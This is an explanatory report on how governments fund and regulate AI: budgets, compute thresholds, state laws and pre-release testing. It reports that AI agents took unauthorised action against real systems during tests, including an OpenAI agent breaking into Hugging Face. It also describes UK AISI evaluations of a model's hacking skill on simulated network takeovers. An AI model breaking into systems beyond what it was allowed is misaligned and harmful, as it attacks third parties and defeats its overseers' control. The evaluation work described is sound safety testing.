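# How countries fund and regulate AI, and what safety testing they require before release

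## What is being compared and how the rules arose

Governments influence artificial intelligence (AI) in four main ways. They fund it through research grants, public computing centres and contracts. They regulate particular uses of it, such as chatbots that offer therapy. They regulate the most capable models, regardless of how people later use them. Some governments also test those models with their own staff. The United States, the European Union, China, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and India use these methods to different degrees. They also differ on whether a company must test a highly capable model, report on it or get permission before releasing it.

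Public spending on AI is much smaller than private investment, at least in the United States. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* puts US public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Private investors put $285.9 billion into US AI in 2025 alone. A government that provides so small a share of the funding can steer research, but it can hardly rely on that money to determine how the leading companies behave.

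Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots is a typical rule on a particular use of AI. It requires operators to tell people that they are talking to an AI and bans advertising inside the chat. Colorado's SB 24-205 was broader and would have required risk assessments to guard against discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. The state later repealed and replaced it, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. California's SB 53 is a rule on models. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents, whatever product the model ends up in. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is an example of government testing, by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a UK government body that has measured models' hacking skills since 2023.

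### The basic terms

A *model* is the trained part of an AI product. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that runs on GPT models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Because that standard keeps changing, several legislatures have settled on a measure they can count, *training compute*, which is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation with decimal numbers.

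*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes California's threshold as 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The US government used the same number in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which also covered any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would need 10^6 seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, and longer in practice.

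The EU uses a wider term, *general-purpose AI model*, for a model that can competently do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Its AI Act puts heavier duties on general-purpose models that carry what it calls systemic risk.

*Pre-deployment testing* means measuring a model's dangerous capabilities, and how well its safeguards work, before release. Much of this testing is *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system fail. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies ran pre-deployment tests in 2025 and could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards.

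A *safety framework* is a developer's written plan for handling severe risks. It states which risks the developer tests for, what level of risk triggers action, and what the developer then does. A simplified entry might read: "If our tests show that a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, we will not release it without filters that block that help." Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. A *model report* covers the tests, risks and safeguards for one model at release, so a company can have one framework and many model reports. The US developers Anthropic and OpenAI call their model reports system cards.

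An *external evaluator* is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or audits its safety practices. According to Tam's *United States*, Illinois will require independent audits of compliance every year from 2028. The auditors will be external evaluators.

Governments can enforce *binding law* with penalties or orders, but they cannot enforce *soft law*, which covers guidelines, codes and pledges. The EU has both a binding AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. Simply counting the countries with "AI rules" hides this important distinction. Schwab and colleagues reviewed each provision in the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions on at least three of the four topics the researchers looked for (risk assessment,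 evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

### Why a rule on a model differs from a rule on a use

Training determines most of what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images can appear anywhere people can use the model. A regulator who supervises one app can punish its operator, but the ability remains in every other product that runs on the same model. The regulator also cannot learn what the model can do by examining the app, because each product shows only a few of the model's many uses.

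Across the twenty jurisdictions, prohibitions address how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. The researchers argue that enforcement therefore comes only after harm has occurred. That may be tolerable for an unfair loan decision, because a court can order compensation, but it is much worse for a biological weapon.

Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks that countries without a frontier developer have little prospect of constraining the companies that build these models, and would do better to govern how people deploy them. He has a point about leverage, since such a country can neither license nor tax these companies but already supervises the banks, platforms and public bodies that buy their products. But his argument is about what these countries can achieve, and somebody still has to deal with the model if the danger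 comes from the model itself.

A model's abilities can also improve after its initial training. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from this later stage, when developers refine a model for specific tasks or let it use more computing power while it produces an answer. UK AISI saw the second effect in its exercises, where models got further into a simulated attack the more text testers let them process. Training compute excludes the computing power spent on answering, so a legal threshold based on it is at best a rough guide to what a model can do for a well-funded user.

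### From the US order of 2023 to the elections of 2026

The first rules aimed at frontier models appeared in late 2023. Stanford HAI lists the main steps of 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the history of the US testing and reporting orders, and AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* covers the elections at the end of the period.

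| Date | Where | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 October 2023 | United States | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which makes developers of the largest models report to the government |
| 2024 | European Union | The EU adopts the AI Act |
| 20 January 2025 | United States | President Trump revokes Order 14110 |
| 2 February 2025 | European Union | The AI Act's first bans on particular uses take effect |
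| 2 August 2025 | European Union | The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | California | Governor Newsom signs SB 53, which New York and Illinois later copy |
| December 2025 | United States | Trump signs an order against state AI laws |
| January 2026 | California | SB 53 takes effect |
| 7 April 2026 | United States | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
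| 2 June 2026 | United States | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary government testing before release |
| 21 July 2026 | United States | OpenAI discloses that an agent built on its models broke into another company's systems |
| August 2026 | European Union | The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models begin |
| 3 November 2026 | United States | Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections |

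Later rules reuse several parts of Order 14110, which told the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting duties within 90 days under the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defence. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or intending to, had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the training process. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy), how they guarded those weights, the results of their red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, had written guidance on such tests, companies were to include any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

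The order defined these models as broadly trained, with at least tens of billions of parameters and high performance, or the potential for it, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make weapons or evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards for users. The order also covered planned training, and a model's capabilities are hard to know before it exists, so the order set a provisional compute threshold, which a company can check before training starts. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

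The reporting section required companies to share information, but it had no step at which an official approved or refused a release. Trump still revoked the order on his first day in office, arguing that it burdened companies and hindered innovation, according to CIO Dive. The distinction between binding and soft law does not capture how easily such a rule can be ended. The duty was binding, but it was created by a presidential order, so the next president could revoke it alone.

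Behind the reversal is what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The federal government chose to wait, but the US Senate struck a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill on 1 July 2025, and California signed SB 53 less than three months later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. State laws thus restored much of what the federal government had stopped asking for in January 2025, and they do not lapse when a new president takes office.

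Pre-release testing returned to the federal agenda in 2026 because of what new models could do. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited set of organisations in April, was very good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* credits that release and a similar system from OpenAI with changing the administration's mind. The order that followed in June lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to their models. In July, UK AISI and two developers each published accounts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*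 (2026), the break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so a rule that takes effect only at release would have come too late to prevent it.

UK AISI, whose testers do not work for Anthropic, measured the April jump. One set of tasks was "capture the flag", in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. The harder exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the testers estimate would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

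With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate from about one in ten to six in ten. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks when given access and told to do so, but the institute cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second exercise built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

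Some sceptics think Anthropic oversold Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair argument that Mythos was not unique, but a weaker one against testing, because it means at least two companies had models with these abilities.

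Congress will now mostly decide whether voluntary access becomes a legal duty. Several bills that would require audits, incident reports or evaluation before release were still pending in late November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Trump has promised both to use his veto and to work with Democrats, according to *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* (Landers, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present, so Democrats would need substantial Republican support. WilmerHale thinks Congress is unlikely to broadly override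 the state laws in the meantime, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

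## How public spending on AI is counted

Governments often pay for AI out of larger budgets for science, health or defence, so any national total is partly an estimate. Luong (2024), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, reported that the country's two largest funders of basic research, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the National Natural Science Foundation, dedicated $23.8 billion and $6 billion to it in 2023. Some of the Foundation's money went to deep learning and brain-inspired AI, but both totals cover basic research in general. Counting the full budgets as AI spending would include a lot of unrelated research, such as chemistry, while counting only projects with AI in the title would miss some of the AI spending.

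Totals also differ because people count the money at different stages. A government may announce one sum and budget another, and its agencies then sign awards that pay out over several years. The gap between stages can be large, as with China's government guidance funds, state-initiated funds that invest in chosen industries. Chinese officials had reportedly set up 2,107 of these funds by 2022, with a combined target of $1.86 trillion, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The funds had raised only $940 billion, about half the target, according to a 2023 report, and some of that came from private investors.

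### How the AI Index counts

Stanford HAI counts public spending on AI using public records of government awards rather than announcements. For the US, it takes contracts from the federal procurement database and grants from USAspending, a public website of federal awards. It also counts Other Transaction Agreements, which are flexible deals outside the normal purchasing rules. For Europe, it uses Tenders Electronic Daily, where public bodies must publish tenders above certain values, and for the UK it adds the national contract websites.

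The team translates the records into English and searches them for AI-related terms. The core of its word list comes from an OECD study of government-funded research. Software suggested further terms that appear in similar contexts, and people checked the suggestions. Two language-processing models then score how likely each match is to concern AI. The researchers read every match that scores below 20 percent and all high-value tenders, and accept the rest.

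The index then adds up the money. For the US, it counts obligations, which are legal commitments to pay. Agencies often amend old awards, which complicates the count. Suppose an agency gave a hospital $10 million in 2016 to study medical scans, then added $2 million in 2022 for machine learning. Earlier editions of the index would have counted the full $12 million, most of it in years before the project involved AI. The 2026 edition would count only the $2 million and whatever the agency adds later.

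This method produces the $20.4 billion for 2013–2024. Stanford HAI breaks it down as follows, with the amounts per resident converted here from its figures per 100,000 people:

| US federal awards | Number | Total | Median award | Per resident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grants | 22,364 | $15.9 billion | $304,000 | $47.29 |
| Contracts | 3,347 | $3.9 billion | $150,000 | $11.73 |
| Other Transaction Agreements | 185 | $0.65 billion | $1 million | $1.95 |

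In the United States, the Department of Defense accounts for 73 percent of the money in AI contracts and other agreements. Most of the grant money comes from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health. A count of contracts therefore mostly measures military buying, while a count of grants mostly measures scientific and medical research.

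Stanford HAI counts only contracts for Europe because it could not collect comparable data on European governments' grants for AI research. The contracts come to about $3.7 billion over the same twelve years, including $1.6 billion from the UK, $505 million from Germany and $320 million from France. The full US total is 5.6 times as large, but it includes grants. US contracts alone come to about $4.6 billion, or 1.25 times the European figure.

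The UK and US counts also have smaller gaps. The UK figure leaves out Northern Ireland, whose procurement website offers no way to download the data. In the US, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that 49 agencies did not report to USAspending. Their net spending on all purposes exceeded $5 billion in fiscal year 2022, but the amount that went to AI is unknown.

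### The US and the UK per person

The US spent nearly three times as much as the UK in total, but it has about five times as many people, so the UK spent more per person. The US government committed $13.68 per resident to contracts and other agreements over the twelve years. The UK's $1.59 billion, divided among roughly 69 million people, comes to about $23 each.

The UK figure may be too high. British public bodies often buy through *framework agreements*, which fix the terms and a maximum budget for later purchases, and the published record usually gives that maximum. If a health service signs a framework worth up to $100 million and then orders $30 million of software, the index still counts $100 million. US obligations are much closer to what agencies end up paying. The UK would fall behind the US per person if its public bodies spent less than about 60 percent of the recorded amounts.

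The UK's per-person figure also depends heavily on one year. The country's running total rose from $0.17 billion in 2020 to $0.77 billion in 2021, then by only $0.08 billion in 2022. A single large framework or several big contracts in the same year could explain the jump. Without the $600 million added in 2021, the UK figure drops to about $14 per person, roughly level with the US.

The previous edition of the index ranked the two countries in the opposite order by spending per person. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reported $5.2 billion in US contracts and $568 million in UK contracts for 2013–2023, or about $16 and $8 per person. The 2026 edition reports $3.2 billion and $1.14 billion for the same years. The new way of adding up amended awards probably explains much of the US decrease, but it applies only to US data, so it cannot explain why the UK total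 doubled.

Most of the UK money added in the newer data is from before 2023. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) put UK contracts in 2023 at $263 million, close to the newer estimate for that year. That leaves about $306 million for 2013–2022 in the older data, whereas the newer data has $600 million in 2021 alone. The UK's lead per person therefore depends heavily on 2021 awards that the older edition missed or valued much lower.

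Stanford HAI itself warned in 2025 that comparing countries directly on these figures was premature. The index is more useful for following one country over time within a single edition. US grants, for instance, reached $5.05 billion in 2024, almost a third of their total since 2013.

### Private money under a public label

Some published totals are wrong. A table from the asset manager Franklin Templeton lists $471 billion of "Government AI Investment Commitments" by the United States for 2013–2024, 23 times the Stanford estimate. It also lists $119 billion for China and $28 billion for the UK, and cites the 2025 AI Index as its source.

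The same numbers appear there in a chart of private investment in AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives $470.9 billion for the US, $119.3 billion for China and $28.2 billion for the UK. Nine of the ten countries in Franklin Templeton's table match this chart after rounding, while Israel has $13 billion in the table and $15.0 billion in the chart. Someone at Franklin Templeton most likely put the wrong heading on the column. A reader could have caught the error without the chart, because $471 billion over twelve years averages $39 billion a year, more than six times what Stanford HAI found for 2024, the highest year in its series.

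### China's guidance funds

The best-known estimate for China comes from a study of the guidance funds, *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, by Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024). They identified 1,863 funds with a total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023, and found that the funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms since 2000.

The researchers took lists of funds and deals from two commercial databases and matched them with the shareholder records of Chinese companies. About a quarter of the money went directly into companies. The rest passed through other funds, many of which invested in further funds. The researchers therefore traced the shareholdings through up to four layers, stopping when they reached a company that produces goods or services. They connected more than 90 percent of the money to such companies. Part of the deal data is self-reported, and the researchers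 warn that it may overrepresent prominent and successful investments.

One estimate of public spending on AI classed a firm as an AI firm if its business description in the official company register contained certain keywords. These included "machine learning" and "computer vision", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and about 1.4 million registered firms qualified. A company that installs automated packing lines could be one of them, and any state investment in it would then count in full as AI spending.

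The $912 billion figure has been used to mean different things. Beraja and colleagues call it the funds' total capital in their data section, but say in their introduction that the funds invested this amount over a decade. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, repeats the second description and adds that 23 percent of the money went to 1.4 million AI-related firms. But 1.4 million is the number of AI firms in the register, and fewer than 10,000 of them received any of the money.

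The $912 billion is also probably capital because the funds seem to have invested less than that. If $184 billion is 23 percent of what they invested, they invested about $800 billion. The other $112 billion or so may not have been invested yet, or may have gone somewhere the researchers could not trace.

Even the $184 billion from Chinese guidance funds isn't comparable to the $15.9 billion in US grants. A guidance fund buys a share of a company and may get its money back with a profit, while grants aren't repaid. State-owned companies and banks supply a significant part of the funds' capital, so not all of the money comes from government budgets. The Chinese figure includes local governments and starts in 2000, while the US figure is only federal and starts in 2013. The two studies also identify AI spending differently. Stanford HAI checks whether each award involves AI, while Beraja and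 colleagues look for AI in the description of the firm. If the US figure were counted by firm, every federal payment to Microsoft would probably be included.

Beraja and colleagues give two figures for China that are closer to the American categories. They put government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year and cite an estimate of up to $10 billion for public AI research and development in 2018. The US figures for 2024 are $0.8 billion in contracts and other agreements, and $5.05 billion in grants. China may well spend more in both categories, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the Chinese research figure is an upper limit and neither Chinese estimate used the word list and checks that Stanford HAI applied to US awards.

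Computer chips make it even harder to decide what counts as AI spending. China's national chip fund has had three rounds, worth $21.8 billion, $29 billion and $47.5 billion, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. They total about $98 billion, more than half the guidance-fund estimate for AI firms. AI developers depend on advanced chips, but so do phone and car makers. The guidance-fund study used no keywords for chips, so it counts a chipmaker only if the company's registration mentions something like AI or automation. An analyst could defend including or excluding the chip fund, as long as they treat other countries' chip subsidies the same way.

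### Questions to ask of a national total

- Is it an announcement, a budget, a contract ceiling, a legal commitment or a payment?
- How many years does it cover?
- Does all of it come from the government, or does it include private investors and state-owned companies?
- Are research grants in it, and does it cover regional and local governments?
- Does the government give the money away, buy something with it, or expect it back?
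- Does "AI" describe the individual project, the company that receives the money, or a whole industry including chips?

Franklin Templeton reports that Japan's first national AI plan commits roughly $6.3 billion over five years, or about $1.3 billion a year. The plan also covers robotics and the use of AI in industry, and Japan may end up spending more or less than planned. The $6.3 billion is not comparable with the $5.9 billion that US agencies committed in 2024, because the US figure covers a single year and consists of awards the agencies had already made.

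## How governments spend on AI: research, computing, investment and purchasing

Governments pay for AI in five main ways. They give grants to researchers, provide computing power, invest in companies, buy AI products for their own use, and pay for things AI companies need, such as power lines and land. South Korea's budget is a useful place to start because the country does all five and its parliament votes on the amounts every year.

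In August 2025, the South Korean government proposed spending 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, The Asia Business Daily reported. Of this, 7.5 trillion won was for talent and infrastructure, and 2.6 trillion was for getting industry, the public sector and ordinary people to use AI, according to ANKASAM's *South Korea triples AI spending in 2026 budget plan*. The final budget included 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) for AI. That was nearly triple the previous year's amount, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025).

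The 2027 budget, which parliament passed on 2 December 2026, gives the science ministry 9.4 trillion won for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). When the government proposed this amount in September, Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) put it at 57 percent of all government spending on AI. The total would then be about 16.5 trillion won ($12.4 billion), two thirds more than the 9.9 trillion won for 2026. Jun (2026), in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*, gives a total of 21.3 trillion won, but this includes spending on the semiconductor industry and so isn't comparable with the 2026 figure.

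Critics of the 2026 budget thought spending was growing faster than planning. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026*, they complained that ministries had coordinated poorly and that the government had exempted some projects from the usual preliminary review. Planning matters most for computing, because AI chips become outdated quickly and a government that buys them before it knows who will use them wastes part of their useful life.

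### Research grants

To award research grants in the United States, Congress first approves an agency's budget, then the agency invites proposals and reviewers judge them. The agency then selects projects, negotiates terms and commits the money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services provided about 42 percent of federal AI grant money and the National Science Foundation (NSF) about 38 percent, according to Stanford HAI. Each provided roughly $2 billion.

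The Department of Energy provided only 6 percent, but it now leads the government's flagship programme for AI in science, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The programme is supposed to give scientists a shared platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, government data and AI models. In one planned project, the health department will contribute data on childhood cancers, and the Energy Department's supercomputers will train models on hundreds of rare subtypes. Other projects concern power grids, new materials and the design of weapons components.

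The Energy Department announced the first awards, worth more than $320 million, in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). In July 2026 it selected another 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that $293 million is available, an average of about $1 million per project. The largest project, on nuclear energy, will get $60 million over three years. None of this money was certain in July, because the department could still cancel a selection while negotiating the terms.

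On the same day, the White House announced a much larger sum in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). More than 15 agencies are to contribute awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. The White House did not break the $5 billion down by agency or year, or say how much of it was new. Even if the December awards and the July projects both count towards the total, they add up to about $613 million, or about an eighth of it. The rest may well be real, but the announcement does not show who would receive it.

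The Genesis Mission may also take money from other science. For 2027, the president asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department office that runs the programme and $7.14 billion for the department's Office of Science, down from $8.25 billion in 2026. Biological and environmental research would lose more than half of its budget. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes the $1.2 billion as money moved from the Office of Science to the office that runs Genesis. The White House budget summary instead says that $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers would come from clean-energy funds in a Biden-era infrastructure law.

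The House of Representatives' spending bill of May 2026 instead gave the new AI office nothing and the Office of Science $8.53 billion, more than in 2026. The bill also gave the Office of Science's own computing programme about $70 million more than the president had requested, so the lack of money for the AI office does not mean the House wanted less AI research.

It is too early to know what the Genesis Mission has produced. Its goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which will be hard to check because people disagree about how to measure scientific productivity. The number of papers published, for example, would be a poor measure because the programme makes papers easier to write.

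South Korean scientists also worry about AI crowding out other fields. In the 2027 plan, the science ministry's AI budget grew by 84 percent, while the government's total research budget grew by 11 percent. Vice minister Gu Hyuk-chae answered that basic research, at around 3 trillion won, was still getting more than the year before. He added that the government's new research projects include nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology.

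### Public computing

Training or studying large models takes a lot of computing power, mostly from *graphics processing units* (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculations in AI. Few universities can afford enough GPUs. A government can buy the machines itself, persuade companies to share theirs, or help researchers pay to rent them.

The US relies heavily on shared resources for AI research. In January 2024, the NSF started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computers, data and models from federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects and has over 25 private partners. It was due to end in January 2026, but the NSF is now making it permanent (Government Executive, 2026).

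The NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, according to Bruch (2026). The award came a year after the NSF published its call for proposals in September 2025. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* explains that the money pays for staff, coordination and user support, but not for research or equipment. This is a cheap way for the government to support hundreds of projects. But researchers depend on what the partners choose to offer, and a company that needs its chips for paying customers may offer less.

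The Energy Department also works with companies to build larger machines. Its timeline for AI supercomputers includes Lux, a partnership with the chip designer AMD, and Equinox and Solstice, both partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia, according to a Department of Energy (2026) presentation.

South Korea buys chips with public money. In May 2025, parliament added 1.9 trillion won for AI to that year's budget, and the science ministry planned to use it to obtain 10,000 GPUs within the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Supplementary Budget of 1.9 Trillion Won Finalized*. The ministry took about a month to choose the cloud companies, including Kakao, to carry out the purchase. In July it announced that it would get 13,000 GPUs, 3,000 more than planned, for 1.46 trillion won, according to the OECD.

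South Korea's plan for 2026 included another 15,000 GPUs, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea to sharply increase spending to power AI-based growth*. For 2027, the government proposed to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and 800 billion won on training data, according to Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026). The aim was for Korea to develop its own frontier model. The final budget has 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent together, so parliament probably kept most of the 2027 proposal.

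The government expects to pay 390 million won ($294,000) per GPU in 2027, up from about 112 million won ($85,000) in 2025. The newer chips are more powerful, and the prices may include different amounts of other equipment, such as servers and cables. The three purchases add up to 38,000 GPUs, or 15 percent of the 260,000 advanced GPUs the science ministry wants the country to have. Most of the rest would have to come from private companies or later budgets.

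Some governments help users pay for computing instead. Canada is doing this through a fund, alongside public supercomputers, according to Chatham House, a British think tank. India subsidises GPU time for start-ups and researchers through its IndiaAI Mission, and several Chinese cities give small companies vouchers for GPU time. This way, the government doesn't have to guess which chips people will need in three years. However, a subsidy can simply raise prices if there are too few GPUs to rent.

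The EU and its member states buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC. The number of AI supercomputers with public involvement in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, and Stanford HAI credits most of that growth to coordinated programmes such as EuroHPC. In 2025, the European Commission also announced much larger centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. It wants public funds from its InvestAI programme and private investors to share the cost.

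Stanford HAI used data from Epoch AI to count such machines around the world:

| Region | Public or part-public AI supercomputers, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| China | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 |
| North America | 41 |
| East Asia and Pacific, without China | 27 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 |
| South Asia | 2 |

China has about 40 percent of the machines in this count, but not necessarily 40 percent of the computing power, because a small machine counts as much as a huge one. The count covers only large clusters of the kind that developers use to train advanced models. It also leaves out clusters owned by companies, which hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing and often rent time on it to governments. A country with few public machines, especially the US, may therefore still have plenty of computing power available.

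### State investment

Governments can also invest in companies, directly or through funds. China has done this on the largest scale. Beraja and colleagues traced $184 billion from its guidance funds to AI firms, even though the funds raised far less than their target. In early 2025, China also set up a national fund for AI.

South Korea is setting up a National Growth Fund of more than 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) over five years for AI and other strategic industries. Its main attraction for private investors is that the state takes the first losses, according to *2026 Budget*, a briefing by the consultancy GR Korea. Suppose the state puts 20 billion won into a data centre, private investors put in 80 billion, and the project loses 15 billion. The state would bear the entire loss, whereas private investors would lose 12 billion if losses were shared in proportion. Private investors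 would lose money only after the state's 20 billion was gone.

This lets a government attract a lot of private money with a small contribution, but it also gives investors less reason to be careful. An investor who is protected from the first 20 billion won of losses may accept a project they would otherwise have turned down. The results therefore depend heavily on who chooses the projects and whether private investors still have enough to lose.

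The 2026 budget included 1 trillion won for the fund, according to Financial News. If the fund spreads its spending evenly, it will need at least 20 trillion won a year, so the budget covered about a twentieth of the first year's spending.

Parliament created another fund in December 2026, the Future Fund, to invest unexpectedly high tax revenue from the booming chip industry. The government had proposed a size of 162.3 trillion won (about $122 billion), while the conservative opposition wanted to use the revenue to pay off government debt. The two sides agreed to create the fund but to let the government change the fund's spending by at most 20 percent without asking parliament, down from 30 percent, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026). The fund is meant for new industries and poorer regions in general, and it is not yet clear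 how much will go to AI.

The Gulf states can draw on their oil wealth to fund AI. The United Arab Emirates has committed to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure, according to Chatham House. It will also host the first foreign site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The site will have a capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns HUMAIN, an AI company that is developing Arabic language models. The Saudi AI strategy also aims to attract at least $20 billion in investment, but this target is not a measure of government spending.

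### Purchasing

When a government buys AI, it gets something it can use straight away. In the US, the military accounted for 74 percent of the $810 million in federal AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The Treasury accounted for 7 percent and the Department of Veterans Affairs for 5 percent.

Much of this money goes to contractors near Washington that are little known outside government. Companies in Virginia received $1.09 billion between 2013 and 2024, more than those in California, where many of the leading AI developers are based. The largest recipient in the country was ECS, a Virginia company. California ranks first for grants, however, followed by Massachusetts and New York. Federal purchasing has therefore mostly paid for applying AI inside government, and it gave the government little influence over frontier developers during those years.

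European governments awarded about $1.25 billion in AI contracts in 2024, including $454 million from the UK and $207 million from Germany. General government bodies accounted for 63 percent of the European total, and health and education for about 14 percent each. Stanford HAI does not list defence separately for Europe, so its data cannot show whether European militaries account for a smaller share of AI contract spending than the US military does.

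British spending is also concentrated in a few large contracts. The UK awarded 738 AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, worth $2.2 million on average, but the typical contract was worth less than $500,000. The largest contracts may matter most for AI policy, but their published values may only be the most that can be spent under a framework agreement.

South Korea's government set aside 250 billion won ($188 million) in its 2027 plan for "Everyone's AI", a project to provide AI services that the whole population can use. It chose three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, to provide them. This gives Korean developers a large domestic customer, which grants alone would not do. But people may still prefer ChatGPT or another foreign product, and the government would then have paid for services that few people use.

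### Land, power and tax

AI data centres and chip factories need large sites, a lot of electricity and, often, a lot of water. Governments can help with all of these without paying AI companies directly.

South Korea's budget proposal for 2027 shows how such costs add up. Most of these projects serve chip factories or industrial sites in general, so only part of the benefit goes to AI:

| Purpose | Amount proposed for 2027 |
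| --- | --- |
| Grid stabilisation, including batteries | 610.8 billion won |
| New capital for the state power company | 500 billion won |
| New capital for the state water company | 250 billion won |
| Land to lease and a shared logistics centre | 200 billion won |
| Water supply for industrial sites | 127.7 billion won |
| Power lines and substations for chip sites | 88.1 billion won |

The total is almost 1.8 trillion won ($1.3 billion). The state power company can pass some of this benefit on to every customer on the grid, so it is hard to decide how much of the total counts as support for AI.

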